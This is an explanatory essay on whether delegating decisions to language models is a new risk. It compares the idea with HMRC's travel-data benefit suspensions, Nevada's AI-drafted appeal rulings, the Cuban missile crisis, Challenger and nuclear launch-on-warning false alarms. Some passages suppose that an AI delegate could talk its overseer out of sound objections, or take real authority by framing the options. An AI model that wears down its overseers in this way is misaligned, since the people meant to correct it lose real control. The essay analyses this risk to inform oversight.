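# Is delegating decisions to AI a new kind of risk? Language models compared with procedures, committees and coded rules

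## What does it mean to delegate a decision?

To delegate a decision is to hand it to someone or something else while remaining, at least formally, in charge of it. Governments, armies and companies have long delegated decisions to staff who follow written procedures, to committees, to nuclear alert doctrines that set out in advance how to respond to an attack, and to software that applies a formula. In the last few years they have also started delegating decisions to language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language and can give reasons, reply to objections and carry out tasks. People disagree about whether this brings a new kind of risk or only the familiar risks at higher speed, and much of the disagreement depends on what exactly is handed over when a decision is delegated.

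### One decision, four delegates

Stopping a benefit payment is a useful case because it is a routine office decision that can have serious effects on a family. In the United Kingdom, the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants who move abroad usually lose the right to it, and some never tell HMRC they have left. In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot that used Home Office data on airline passengers to find them. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the public spending watchdog, describes the pilot and the larger rollout that followed.

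In the pilot, the Home Office returned the names of claimants who appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. Experienced clerks handled these cases under a standard operating procedure, a written instruction that fixes in advance what staff do in a given situation. They checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant was still working in the UK, allowing for gaps in pay, occupational pensions and employers based abroad. If they found such work, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. This check removed 12% of the names. Otherwise HMRC opened an enquiry, suspended the payment immediately and wrote to the claimant for proof of residence. The claimant could send the proof and, if the decision still went against them, ask for a reconsideration or appeal. The clerk could also object, in a small way, by noticing that a record didn't look like an emigrant's.

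A panel given the same file would discuss it. Its members would read what the family and the department had sent in, argue if they saw reason to, and return a decision with reasons. Child welfare offices do something similar with hard cases. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that caseworkers facing an ambiguous family situation have traditionally discussed it with colleagues and supervisors. When the delegate is a group, one of its members can object before the family hears anything.

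The first full rollout, in August 2025, came close to delegating the suspension decision to a coded rule, meaning a decision rule or scoring formula run by software, which returns a result without an argument for it. HMRC could not get the experienced staff it had counted on, and it judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff it used instead, so it moved that check to the end of the process. Apart from a few simple checks at the start, such as whether the claimant had died, the match in the travel data now determined whether the money stopped. The match used only identity details and travel records, and it returned a flag. A mother who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and over the land border looked the same in the data as one who had never come back. She could contest the suspension only afterwards, by writing to the department or phoning it.

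HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries this way. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the cases investigated were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot, though it warns that the two stages are hard to compare. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning.

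The nearest real case for the fourth delegate is in Nevada. When somebody there appeals against a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google system, due to go into use in the spring of 2026, that checks the hearing material and related documents against state law and writes a ruling for the referee to sign. The system also provides its own analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some of the documents. The agency's director says his staff have fixed both faults. The contract requires nine out of ten of the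 system's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers.

The claimant still has recourse to the referee, who can refuse to sign, and then to the courts. But unlike the flag from the travel data, the document the referee receives gives reasons and takes the same form as a colleague's ruling. A conversational language model could also answer any doubts the referee raised.

All four versions have a principal, the person or body on whose behalf the decision is made and who should stay in charge of it, and a delegate, to whom or to which the principal hands the decision. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) adds a scope, the set of tasks the delegate may perform, and a corrector, who reviews some of the delegate's outputs and corrects them. In Nevada the referee is the corrector. HMRC's trouble in 2025 came largely from moving its corrector to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.

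### Formal and real authority

The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation says in *Transforming Public Service* (2025) that its referees "retain complete decision-making authority". This may be true and still leave open who decides, because "authority" can mean two things. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Their example is a company whose shareholders have limited control over the board, while top executives dominate the board and often rubber-stamp the projects of the divisions below them.

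Their model has a principal and an agent (the delegate) choosing among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does with probability e. Both probabilities rise with effort, and effort is costly. The principal's best project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth, on average, only a fraction α of that to her, so α measures how far their interests agree. If the principal is informed, she picks her own best project, whatever the agent recommends. If she is not, she accepts the agent's proposal, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. Her expected payoff is therefore

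E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is what the investigating costs her.

Suppose B is 100, the agent is informed 90% of the time, and α is 0.8. A principal who never checks anything gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 100, or 72. If she always checked, she would get 100 minus the effort of checking, so checking adds at most 28. With a better agent, who is informed 98% of the time and has an α of 0.95, she gets about 93 without checking, and checking adds at most 7. If she is busy or the decision is urgent, that gain may not justify the effort, and she can reasonably stop checking. Aghion and Tirole treat overload and urgency as two ordinary reasons that real authority passes to a subordinate. They see a benefit in this as well as a loss, because an agent who expects to have his way works harder to find good projects.

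So a principal who always follows advice keeps formal authority but gives up real authority. She can still say no, but if she would have signed the opposite recommendation just as readily, the recommendation alone determines the outcome. A referee who agrees with a hundred drafts in a row may still have real authority, having read each one and found it sound. The record of signatures is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart one has to know what the referee would have done with a bad draft.

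A delegate can also gain control before the final choice is made. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and notes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority, even where managers keep final approval. For example, a manager may choose freely among three options without knowing that the system left out a fourth.

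### When advice becomes delegation

A definition of delegation based only on the organisation chart will miss many cases if real authority can move without anyone formally transferring it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, instead define it by conduct. On their account, a person delegates to an AI system when they adopt its recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little independent checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less deliberation than they would otherwise have given it. Any one of the three is enough. Someone who asks a language model for background on residence rules isn't necessarily delegating, but they may well be if they stop somebody's payment because of its answer.

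By this definition, Nevada's referees may delegate on a Friday afternoon but not on a Monday morning, even though they use the same software and rulebook. The definition also makes delegation hard to count. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that studies so far mostly record what people intend to do or say they do, and do not establish that delegation in this strong sense is widespread.

How a language model produces its answers affects how far anyone can check them. Developers first train it on a vast amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what text comes next. They then train it on examples and ratings of good answers, and on tasks with checkable results, so that it follows instructions and behaves as they want. Nobody writes its decision rules line by line, as a programmer writes a coded rule. What it tends to treat as a good or reasonable outcome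 comes from the training and the developer's design choices, and the office that uses it has usually chosen neither.

An office can use such a model as an adviser, which drafts, summarises or recommends and leaves the act to a person. It can also run the model as an agent, connected to other software to carry out steps itself. A benefits agent would suspend the payment, send the letter and deal with the reply. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, stress the importance of whether a result can be undone. They count drafting an email as reversible, but not sending it, executing a trade or deleting a database, and they want stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks. Suspending a benefit is only partly reversible, because the office can restore the payments but the family will still have spent weeks without them.

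The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve the machine's output before it takes effect. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts an approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or send it higher up. The paper deals with research teams, but its conditions apply easily to other settings. If they aren't met, the approval risks becoming a formality that leaves the approver to take the blame for outcomes they can't control.

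Even an approver with all these powers may not use them, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss problems it hasn't flagged. For example, the Nevada system left information out of some appeal documents in testing. The drafts presumably didn't mark the gaps, so a referee who checked only what was on the page would have found nothing wrong. The bias isn't universal, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that people also under-use automation or drop it after seeing it make a mistake. Having the machine show its reasons is not a simple cure, because explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI, according to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*.

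The pressure to review quickly comes from the time the tool is supposed to save. According to Nevada's own timings, reported by the Nevada Independent, the tool takes about five minutes to produce a ruling and a person takes another 10 to 30 to review it. Without the tool, the work takes anything from 10 minutes to several hours. The easiest appeals would therefore take longer with the tool, and nearly all the saving would have to come from the complicated ones, where half an hour of review would replace several hours of work. Some of that saving could be real, because reading a draft is quicker than writing one, but Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services doubts it. Okemwa's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* reports Shah's view that a thorough review saves hardly any time and that the promised savings appear only when the review is cursory. Skip Daly,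 a state senator, expects the habit to grow gradually: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

### Two answers and a test

One answer to all this is that only the pace is new. People have always leaned on institutions and experts, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno themselves say, and principals were rubber-stamping their subordinates' proposals long before computers. HMRC cut off thousands of eligible families with just a data match and a form letter. On this view, a language model does what procedures, committees and coded rules did, more cheaply and in greater volume. The remedies are therefore the known ones of keeping a competent corrector, giving the corrector time, and letting people appeal.

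The other answer starts from the agent's ability to argue back, which Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out. In the model, an informed principal overrules the agent whenever she prefers another project, and the agent cannot make her doubt what she has found. This fits a coded rule, which can't reply, but a language model can meet each objection with another argument for as long as the overseer continues. If it is good at this, informing the overseer may no longer be enough to keep her in control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes a related, broader argument that legislatures can safely delegate to central banks and regulators because they can monitor and assess these bodies and take the power back, and that this breaks down if the delegate understands its principal far better than the principal understands it. That argument concerns AI far more capable than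 its overseers, whereas the persuasion argument requires only a delegate that is better at defending a draft than its overseer is at finding fault with it.

Choosing between the two answers requires a test for a difference in kind. A failure counts if slowing the delegate down would not remove it, or if it defeats a check that worked on earlier delegates. Either way, it must be a failure that older delegates did not already produce. When HMRC restarted its programme in March 2026, it at first limited new cases to 50 a week. No cap, however low, would have stopped the travel data from flagging the mother who came home through Dublin, so HMRC had to take claimants like her out of the match. Her case is still not evidence of a new risk from language models, because a coded rule produced it.

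To apply the test to Nevada, we could limit the system to one draft a day and give the referee the whole afternoon to read it. If referees then catch the bad rulings, the problem was haste. If a referee spots the flaw, raises it, gets a fluent reply and signs anyway, more time has not helped. We would still have to show that the same referee would have stood firm if a colleague had written and defended the draft, since people also talk one another out of sound objections.

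## How do procedures and committees go wrong?

HMRC's temporary staff followed their instructions, and eligible families lost money as a result. An office that writes such instructions accepts some mistakes of this sort in exchange for decisions that citizens and merchants can predict and that don't depend on whether a clerk likes the claimant. The German sociologist Max Weber described this benefit in *Economy and Society* (1922), writing that a modern bureaucracy decides by "calculable rules" and "without regard for persons". He compared its advantage over older administration, which depended on favour and personal loyalty, to that of a machine over hand production.

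James March and Herbert Simon gave a more practical reason in *Organizations* (1958). People have limited attention and cannot think through every case afresh, so organisations store their answers as routines, which March and Simon called performance programmes. A familiar signal, such as the alarm in a fire station, sets off steps that the staff already know, and they follow them without searching for alternatives. This lets hundreds of people coordinate without discussing each case.

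A written procedure can improve decisions overall while making them worse for unusual cases. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims, 950 ordinary and 50 odd. Clerks using their own judgement get 90% of both kinds right, or 900 claims. A written procedure gets 98% of the ordinary claims right but only 20% of the odd ones, or 941 claims in total. The office has good reason to adopt the procedure, but people with odd claims now get a wrong decision 80% of the time, up from 10%, and nobody can see this from the overall accuracy alone.

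### Routines in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, eventually agreed to remove the missiles. The political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971) that much of what happened resulted from large organisations following their existing routines, though most accounts had treated the crisis as a contest between two leaders. A leader could choose among those routines but could rarely redesign one in a week.

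Allison's first example is the date of the discovery. An American agent saw the rear of a missile on 12 September, but such reports took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. This one arrived on 21 September, two days after the intelligence chiefs had concluded that the Soviet Union would not send offensive missiles. After China shot down a U-2 spy plane, the committee that approved U-2 flights had kept them away from western Cuba, where the missiles were. It reversed that decision on 4 October. The Air Force and the CIA then argued about whose pilot should fly, and the successful flight took place on 14 October. A senior official also caused some of the delay. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had halted reconnaissance flights to avoid incidents.

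The second example is the set of options Kennedy was given. He and most of his advisers at first liked a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force planned a much larger attack, with as many as 500 sorties against missile sites, airfields and storage depots, and its commander told Kennedy that even a strike limited to the missiles was not certain to destroy more than 90% of them. The planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and therefore likely to escape. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling one took six days, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade. The estimate seems to have influenced him. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship*, he resolved to avoid an invasion once the Joint Chiefs of Staff admitted that they could not guarantee to destroy every missile.

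Allison's claim about the blockade itself has weaker support. Kennedy reportedly ordered the Navy to draw its line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison calculated from the published position of the first ship the Navy boarded that the destroyers had stayed on their original arc, 500 miles out. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* reports that Soviet merchant ships were still stopping at "the 500-mile line" on 31 October, which is consistent with his calculation but doesn't establish that the Navy disobeyed an order.

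Soviet crews laid out the sites in the pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts to recognise them. Allison put this down to routine. Later evidence places more of the responsibility for the missiles' visibility on Khrushchev. According to HistoryNet, his deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, objected at a meeting in May 1962 that Cuba's thin palm trees could not hide the launchers. The general in charge of the missile division noticed the same problem from a helicopter in July, according to an article by Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok excerpted in Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink*. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, an introduction to the many military files Russia declassified in 2022, quotes the two historians' verdict that the deployment was a gamble needing "improbably good luck". The files also show that Soviet equipment corroded and broke down in the tropical climate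 and that Moscow took no action on requests for replacements until August, which was a more bureaucratic failure.

Perhaps the best evidence for Allison's view emerged after he wrote. On 27 October a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and the Air Force sent fighters armed with nuclear missiles to protect it. Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive says that nuclear arming was routine on both sides and that top officials did not know of several such flashpoints. Michael Dobbs, in a 2008 paper for the United States Institute of Peace, also saw the danger in events that neither leader could fully control. But Soviet troops in Cuba had no authority to fire nuclear missiles at the United States without an order from Moscow, according to a passage of Radchenko and Zubok's article reprinted by Current (2023).

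So the episodes support a narrower claim than people often take from Allison. Routines affected when Kennedy learned of the missiles, what he believed he could do about them and what his pilots carried. The two leaders made the decisions to send the missiles, blockade the island and back down. Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, goes further and argues that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book fails to explain the crisis.

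Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, dispute the assumption that simple rules produce simple, predictable behaviour. They take a rule that computes each decision from the previous one, x(next) = 3.7 × x × (1 − x). Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the series never settles down, even though the rule stays the same. In a large rulebook, two rules may also fit the same case, and an outsider can't tell which one the official will apply. Bendor and Hammond offer these as theoretical possibilities and don't claim that any particular agency works this way. Still, if they are right, an office can follow its rules faithfully without being calculable in Weber's sense.

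### When a committee beats its members

Bendor and Hammond also object to the idea that organisations must be as limited as the people in them. An organisation can split a problem among specialists who work at the same time. A committee can do better than its members when their individual mistakes cancel out, and the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 how large that gain could be.

In his theorem a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member picks the correct one with the same probability, p, and the members' judgements are independent, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. With five members and p = 0.7, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

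10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which members are right. Five people who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority about 84% of the time. With eleven people, the figure is 92%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes a correct majority less likely. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

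Real committees seldom meet the condition of independence, if only because their members read the same papers. Suppose the file misleads everybody in one case out of five, and in the other four each member is right 87.5% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority of five is now right only 79% of the time, and a committee of five thousand could not do better than 80%. (A panel of copies of one language model would face a similar ceiling, so far as the copies share their errors.)

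Members also influence one another. In experiments, mock juries have awarded damages higher or lower than any single juror favoured before deliberating, so discussion doesn't always average members' views. The best-known account of how group discussion goes wrong is *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), by the psychologist Irving Janis. Janis argued that in a close-knit group under pressure, the wish to agree crowds out the effort to weigh alternatives. Members keep their doubts to themselves and take one another's silence for agreement, and some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest. His main example was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which he contrasted with the Cuban missile crisis, when many of the same advisers argued freely.

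Sally Fuller and Ramon Aldag criticise the theory as overly deterministic and say it treats groups in isolation from the organisations and politics around them. Experiments have given only mixed support to the claim that close-knit groups are most at risk. Janis also started from well-known fiascos, which makes it easy to find symptoms afterwards. Groups that showed the same symptoms but chose well would have left less evidence.

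### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rings and let hot gas through. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. According to the Online Ethics Center, the engineers first convinced their own vice-president, Robert Lund, and that evening he told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch below 53°F.

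The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from most of the people on the call. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch, though he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the engineers' data didn't change the existing case for flying. The data did have gaps, since a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot past a seal and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify the danger. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their sketches and photographs again until they saw that they were making no progress. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision,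 and Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

The engineers Boisjoly and Thompson did not change their minds, though people sometimes say they were persuaded. Their managers overruled them. Lund was the one who gave up his objection. He told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that they would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

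It is hard to say how much of this was persuasion, because argument and commercial pressure came from the same people in the same conversation. Lund remembered Mulloy's reasoning as strong and said it made him wonder what he had missed. The managers also had technical arguments, including tests in which damaged rings had still sealed. But the Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data, which Mulloy denied. Even so, Lund effectively had a veto and dropped a sound objection after a few hours of discussion, so persuasion was affecting delegated decisions long before language models existed.

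Groupthink only partly explains what happened that night. Nobody answered when a NASA manager asked at the end whether anyone disagreed, and that silence fits Janis's account. But the dissenters had already spoken at length.

Procedures failed as well. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objection. Mulloy regarded it as a matter for his own level because no written launch criterion had been broken. The next morning, an inspection crew measured about 8°F on part of the right-hand booster but did not report it because there was no criterion for surface temperature. Seal damage from earlier flights was also missing from NASA's fault-tracking log, which included only "anomalies", because the booster project had not classed the damage as one.

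### Officials with purposes of their own

A delegate can also put its own interests first. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen assumed that a government bureau tries to get the largest budget it can. The bureau knows what its work costs, the legislature that funds it does not, and the bureau makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the first safety inspection is worth £100 to the legislature, each further one is worth £1 less, and every inspection costs £60. The legislature would do best to buy about 40. But the bureau can offer 80 for £4,800, and the legislature has no reason to refuse because they are worth slightly more than that in total. The loss on the extra 40 inspections then cancels nearly all the benefit of the first 40.

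The main criticism of Niskanen's model is that real legislatures are less helpless than it assumes. They can audit a bureau, ask what 40 inspections would cost, or compare it with another supplier, any of which weakens his result. Officials also don't necessarily care most about the size of their budget. Allison describes the Air Force protesting at a Kennedy budget that gave it about 4% more money, because its share of defence spending had fallen. The part of Niskanen's argument that holds up better is that a delegate that knows more than its principal can use that extra knowledge for its own ends, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms gives it real authority.

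Officials can also refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell outsiders about it. According to Allison, Kennedy had ordered American missiles out of Turkey before the crisis, but they were still there in October 1962. Historians have since doubted that he ever gave a firm order. McDonald kept arguing for a delay after his company had recommended launching, and he later alerted the Commission to the teleconference. Without him, investigators might have taken much longer to learn of the objection. The same freedom lets officials obstruct a sensible policy or leak a secret that should have been kept, so neither more nor less of it is always better for a principal.

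The table sets out these failures for comparison with later delegates, and asks of each whether more time would have helped.

| Failure | Example | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule does not fit the case | The inspection crew's unreported temperatures | Not unless the crew could go beyond the rule |
| Staff narrow the options before the leader chooses | The Air Force's strike plan | Yes: civilian experts found the mistake a week later |
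| A routine leads to an act that no leader chose | Nuclear-armed fighters sent to protect a U-2 | Only if someone had asked what they carried |
| A warning stops below the person who decides | The O-ring objection | Probably not: Mulloy thought the matter closed |
| Committee members share an error | Five people reading one misleading file | Not without new evidence |
| Members keep their doubts to themselves | The Bay of Pigs, on Janis's account | Perhaps, if someone had invited dissent |
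| A checker gives up a sound objection under argument or pressure | Lund | Unclear |
| The delegate uses what it knows for its own ends | Niskanen's bureau | Only if the principal used the time to investigate |
| Officials obstruct or disclose against the principal's wishes | A leak of a secret that deserved keeping | No |

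## What does launch on warning hand over, and to whom?

Launch on warning is a nuclear posture that allows retaliation once sensors report incoming missiles, before any has landed. American officials usually call their version "launch under attack". An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, about as long as Thiokol's staff spent off the line before the company reversed its advice to NASA. Everyone involved in the decision to retaliate, from the warning officer to the president, has to act within that time.

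Launch on warning exists because the only way to save a missile in a fixed silo from an incoming attack is to fire it. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress asked for, points out that submarines at sea are very hard to find and that bombers can move to other bases. In the early 1960s, American radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. Satellites that detect the heat of missile engines later extended this to 25 to 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which made launching before impact much more practical.

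### From the first signal to the order

A satellite detects the heat of a launch within about a minute, and software estimates the number of missiles, the launch area and the likely target area. Officers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that runs the warning system, then judge whether the report is genuine. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and longtime critic of launch on warning, put the time for a first assessment at about three minutes. Ground radars can confirm or contradict the satellite data only some minutes later, once the missiles have climbed into view.

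If the report still looks serious, duty officers bring in more senior people by telephone. Around 1980 the command centres held a basic conference about possible missile launches between 1,500 and 2,000 times a year. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever needed one. So a president hears only about warnings that several other people have taken seriously.

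The president then gets a short briefing, picks from a set of prepared strike plans and confirms his identity with a code. Blair estimates that the silo missiles can launch about five minutes later. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, notes that the president needs nobody else's approval and cannot cancel the order once it has gone out.

Detection, the first assessment and the launch take about nine of the thirty minutes. The rest has to cover the conferences, the search for the president, the briefing and the decision, and estimates of how much is left for the decision vary. Lewis gives the president two or three minutes at best, while The Japan Times (2017) reports Blair's figure of at most ten. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, assumed three to seven. All of these times would be shorter if a submarine fired from near the coast. Brzezinski's military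 assistant, William Odom, once received a false report of a missile launched off Oregon, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Russian leaders may be even worse placed, as Postol (2022) estimates that they would get seven or eight minutes' warning of missiles from an American submarine.

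Launch on warning formally delegates nothing, because the president still decides. In practice, he relies on sensors for the facts and chooses among options that planners wrote long before, with no time to investigate for himself. He resembles the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, who accepts whatever the agent proposes, except that he can also choose to wait. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can always decline to fire and go on gathering information, and that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. They expect strong pressure to fire only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed. Even if an attack destroyed every silo, the submarines could still retaliate. The president's real authority therefore depends largely on whether he believes that waiting is an acceptable risk.

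Chambers and colleagues would still keep the option of launch on warning, because an enemy confident of destroying the missiles on the ground might be more tempted to strike. Insiders have long disagreed about this. The physicist Richard Garwin thought launch on warning could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, who later served in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the Washington Post, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Blair argued that after the option entered American war plans in the late 1970s, commanders put less weight on an older safeguard, confirming that an attack was really under way.

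### Commanders and Perimeter

A government can also delegate launch authority to military commanders in advance. Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in various circumstances. This allows a response even if an attack kills the president or cuts his communications. A commander with this permission can wait until bombs have fallen rather than act on a sensor report. But he might misjudge the situation or exceed his instructions, with nobody above him to stop him.

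The Soviet Union combined advance delegation with automation in a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as Dead Hand. Once somebody had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If it didn't, launch authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could then fire command rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos. People had to switch the system on and fire the rockets, but the sensors and the communications check determined whether the officers had the authority to do so.

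Perimeter's sensors had to detect explosions before it could act, so a false report of approaching missiles could not by itself have set it off. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later defended it by arguing that leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait out a doubtful warning. Blair was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people and so much automation. These views are compatible, because Perimeter could have relieved the pressure on Soviet leaders in a crisis while exposing everyone to a new risk if its sensors or communications failed after someone had switched it on.

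### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a huge Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles displayed at 1,400. The attack was a test simulation whose output ran on the live system for three minutes. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Other warning systems were reporting no launches. Eight minutes after the test data appeared, NORAD was confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

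In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the false alarm, and reported that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault. Popular accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, instead blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The Air Force later spent $16 million on a separate test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

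The false alarms of June 1980 came from messages that NORAD continually sent to the other command centres to check that the lines worked. These messages looked like real attack warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles. Early on 3 June, a faulty chip costing 46 cents began changing some of the zeros to twos. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the command ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Other centres saw different numbers at different times, and at one point a display showed that 220 missiles had already landed.

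The satellites and radars showed nothing, and NORAD told the other centres so within minutes. Yet duty officers later escalated to a threat assessment conference, a command aircraft took off in the Pacific, and the alert lasted about half an hour. The officers apparently had no instructions for a display that nobody believed, so they followed the ones they had. NORAD staff also had no screen showing what their computer was sending, and GAO reports that they added one afterwards. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD tried to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

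On one of these nights, Odom woke Brzezinski to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then rang back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, dated the episode to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

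Defence secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that more false alerts were possible but that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic. He argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

The best-known false alarm came at a tense time, on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer whose job was to assess the report and pass it up the chain of command, judged it false. According to Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, two of his reasons were that a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and that the system was new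 and relatively untested. Physics Today adds that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight and clouds as launches. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

The common claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is hard to establish. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) reports that a salvo of five missiles had already triggered an automatic alert to the general staff. His superiors might have doubted the warning too, and within minutes they would have had the radar data. Still, he gave them the correct assessment when following his instructions would have produced the wrong one. He reached it mainly by considering what an attacker would want to achieve, which the computer had no information about.

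### How much should one warning count?

The officers' scepticism also made sense as arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in any ten-minute window is one in ten million. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and it gives a false alarm in one window out of 100,000. That means a false alarm about every two years and an attack about every 190. Over ten billion windows there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would catch 990, and about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that a single warning is genuine is therefore

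990 / (990 + 100,000) ≈ 1%.

A second sensor of the same quality, such as a radar alongside a satellite, can be used to check the first if their errors are independent. Both sensors would report 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but they would both give a false alarm in only one of the ten billion windows. If both report an attack, it is real about 99.9% of the time. If only the first reports one, and the second should also have seen it, the chance that it is real falls to about one in 10,000. The officers of 1979 and 1980 were in roughly this last situation once they had checked the other sensors.

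This gain shrinks if the sensors share faults. If one false alarm in ten has a shared cause, such as a test scenario fed into both channels, both sensors will give a false alarm together about 10,000 times, and only 9% of double warnings will be genuine. If they share every fault, the figure returns to about 1%, and the second sensor adds nothing. Condorcet's jurors have the same problem when they all read the same misleading file.

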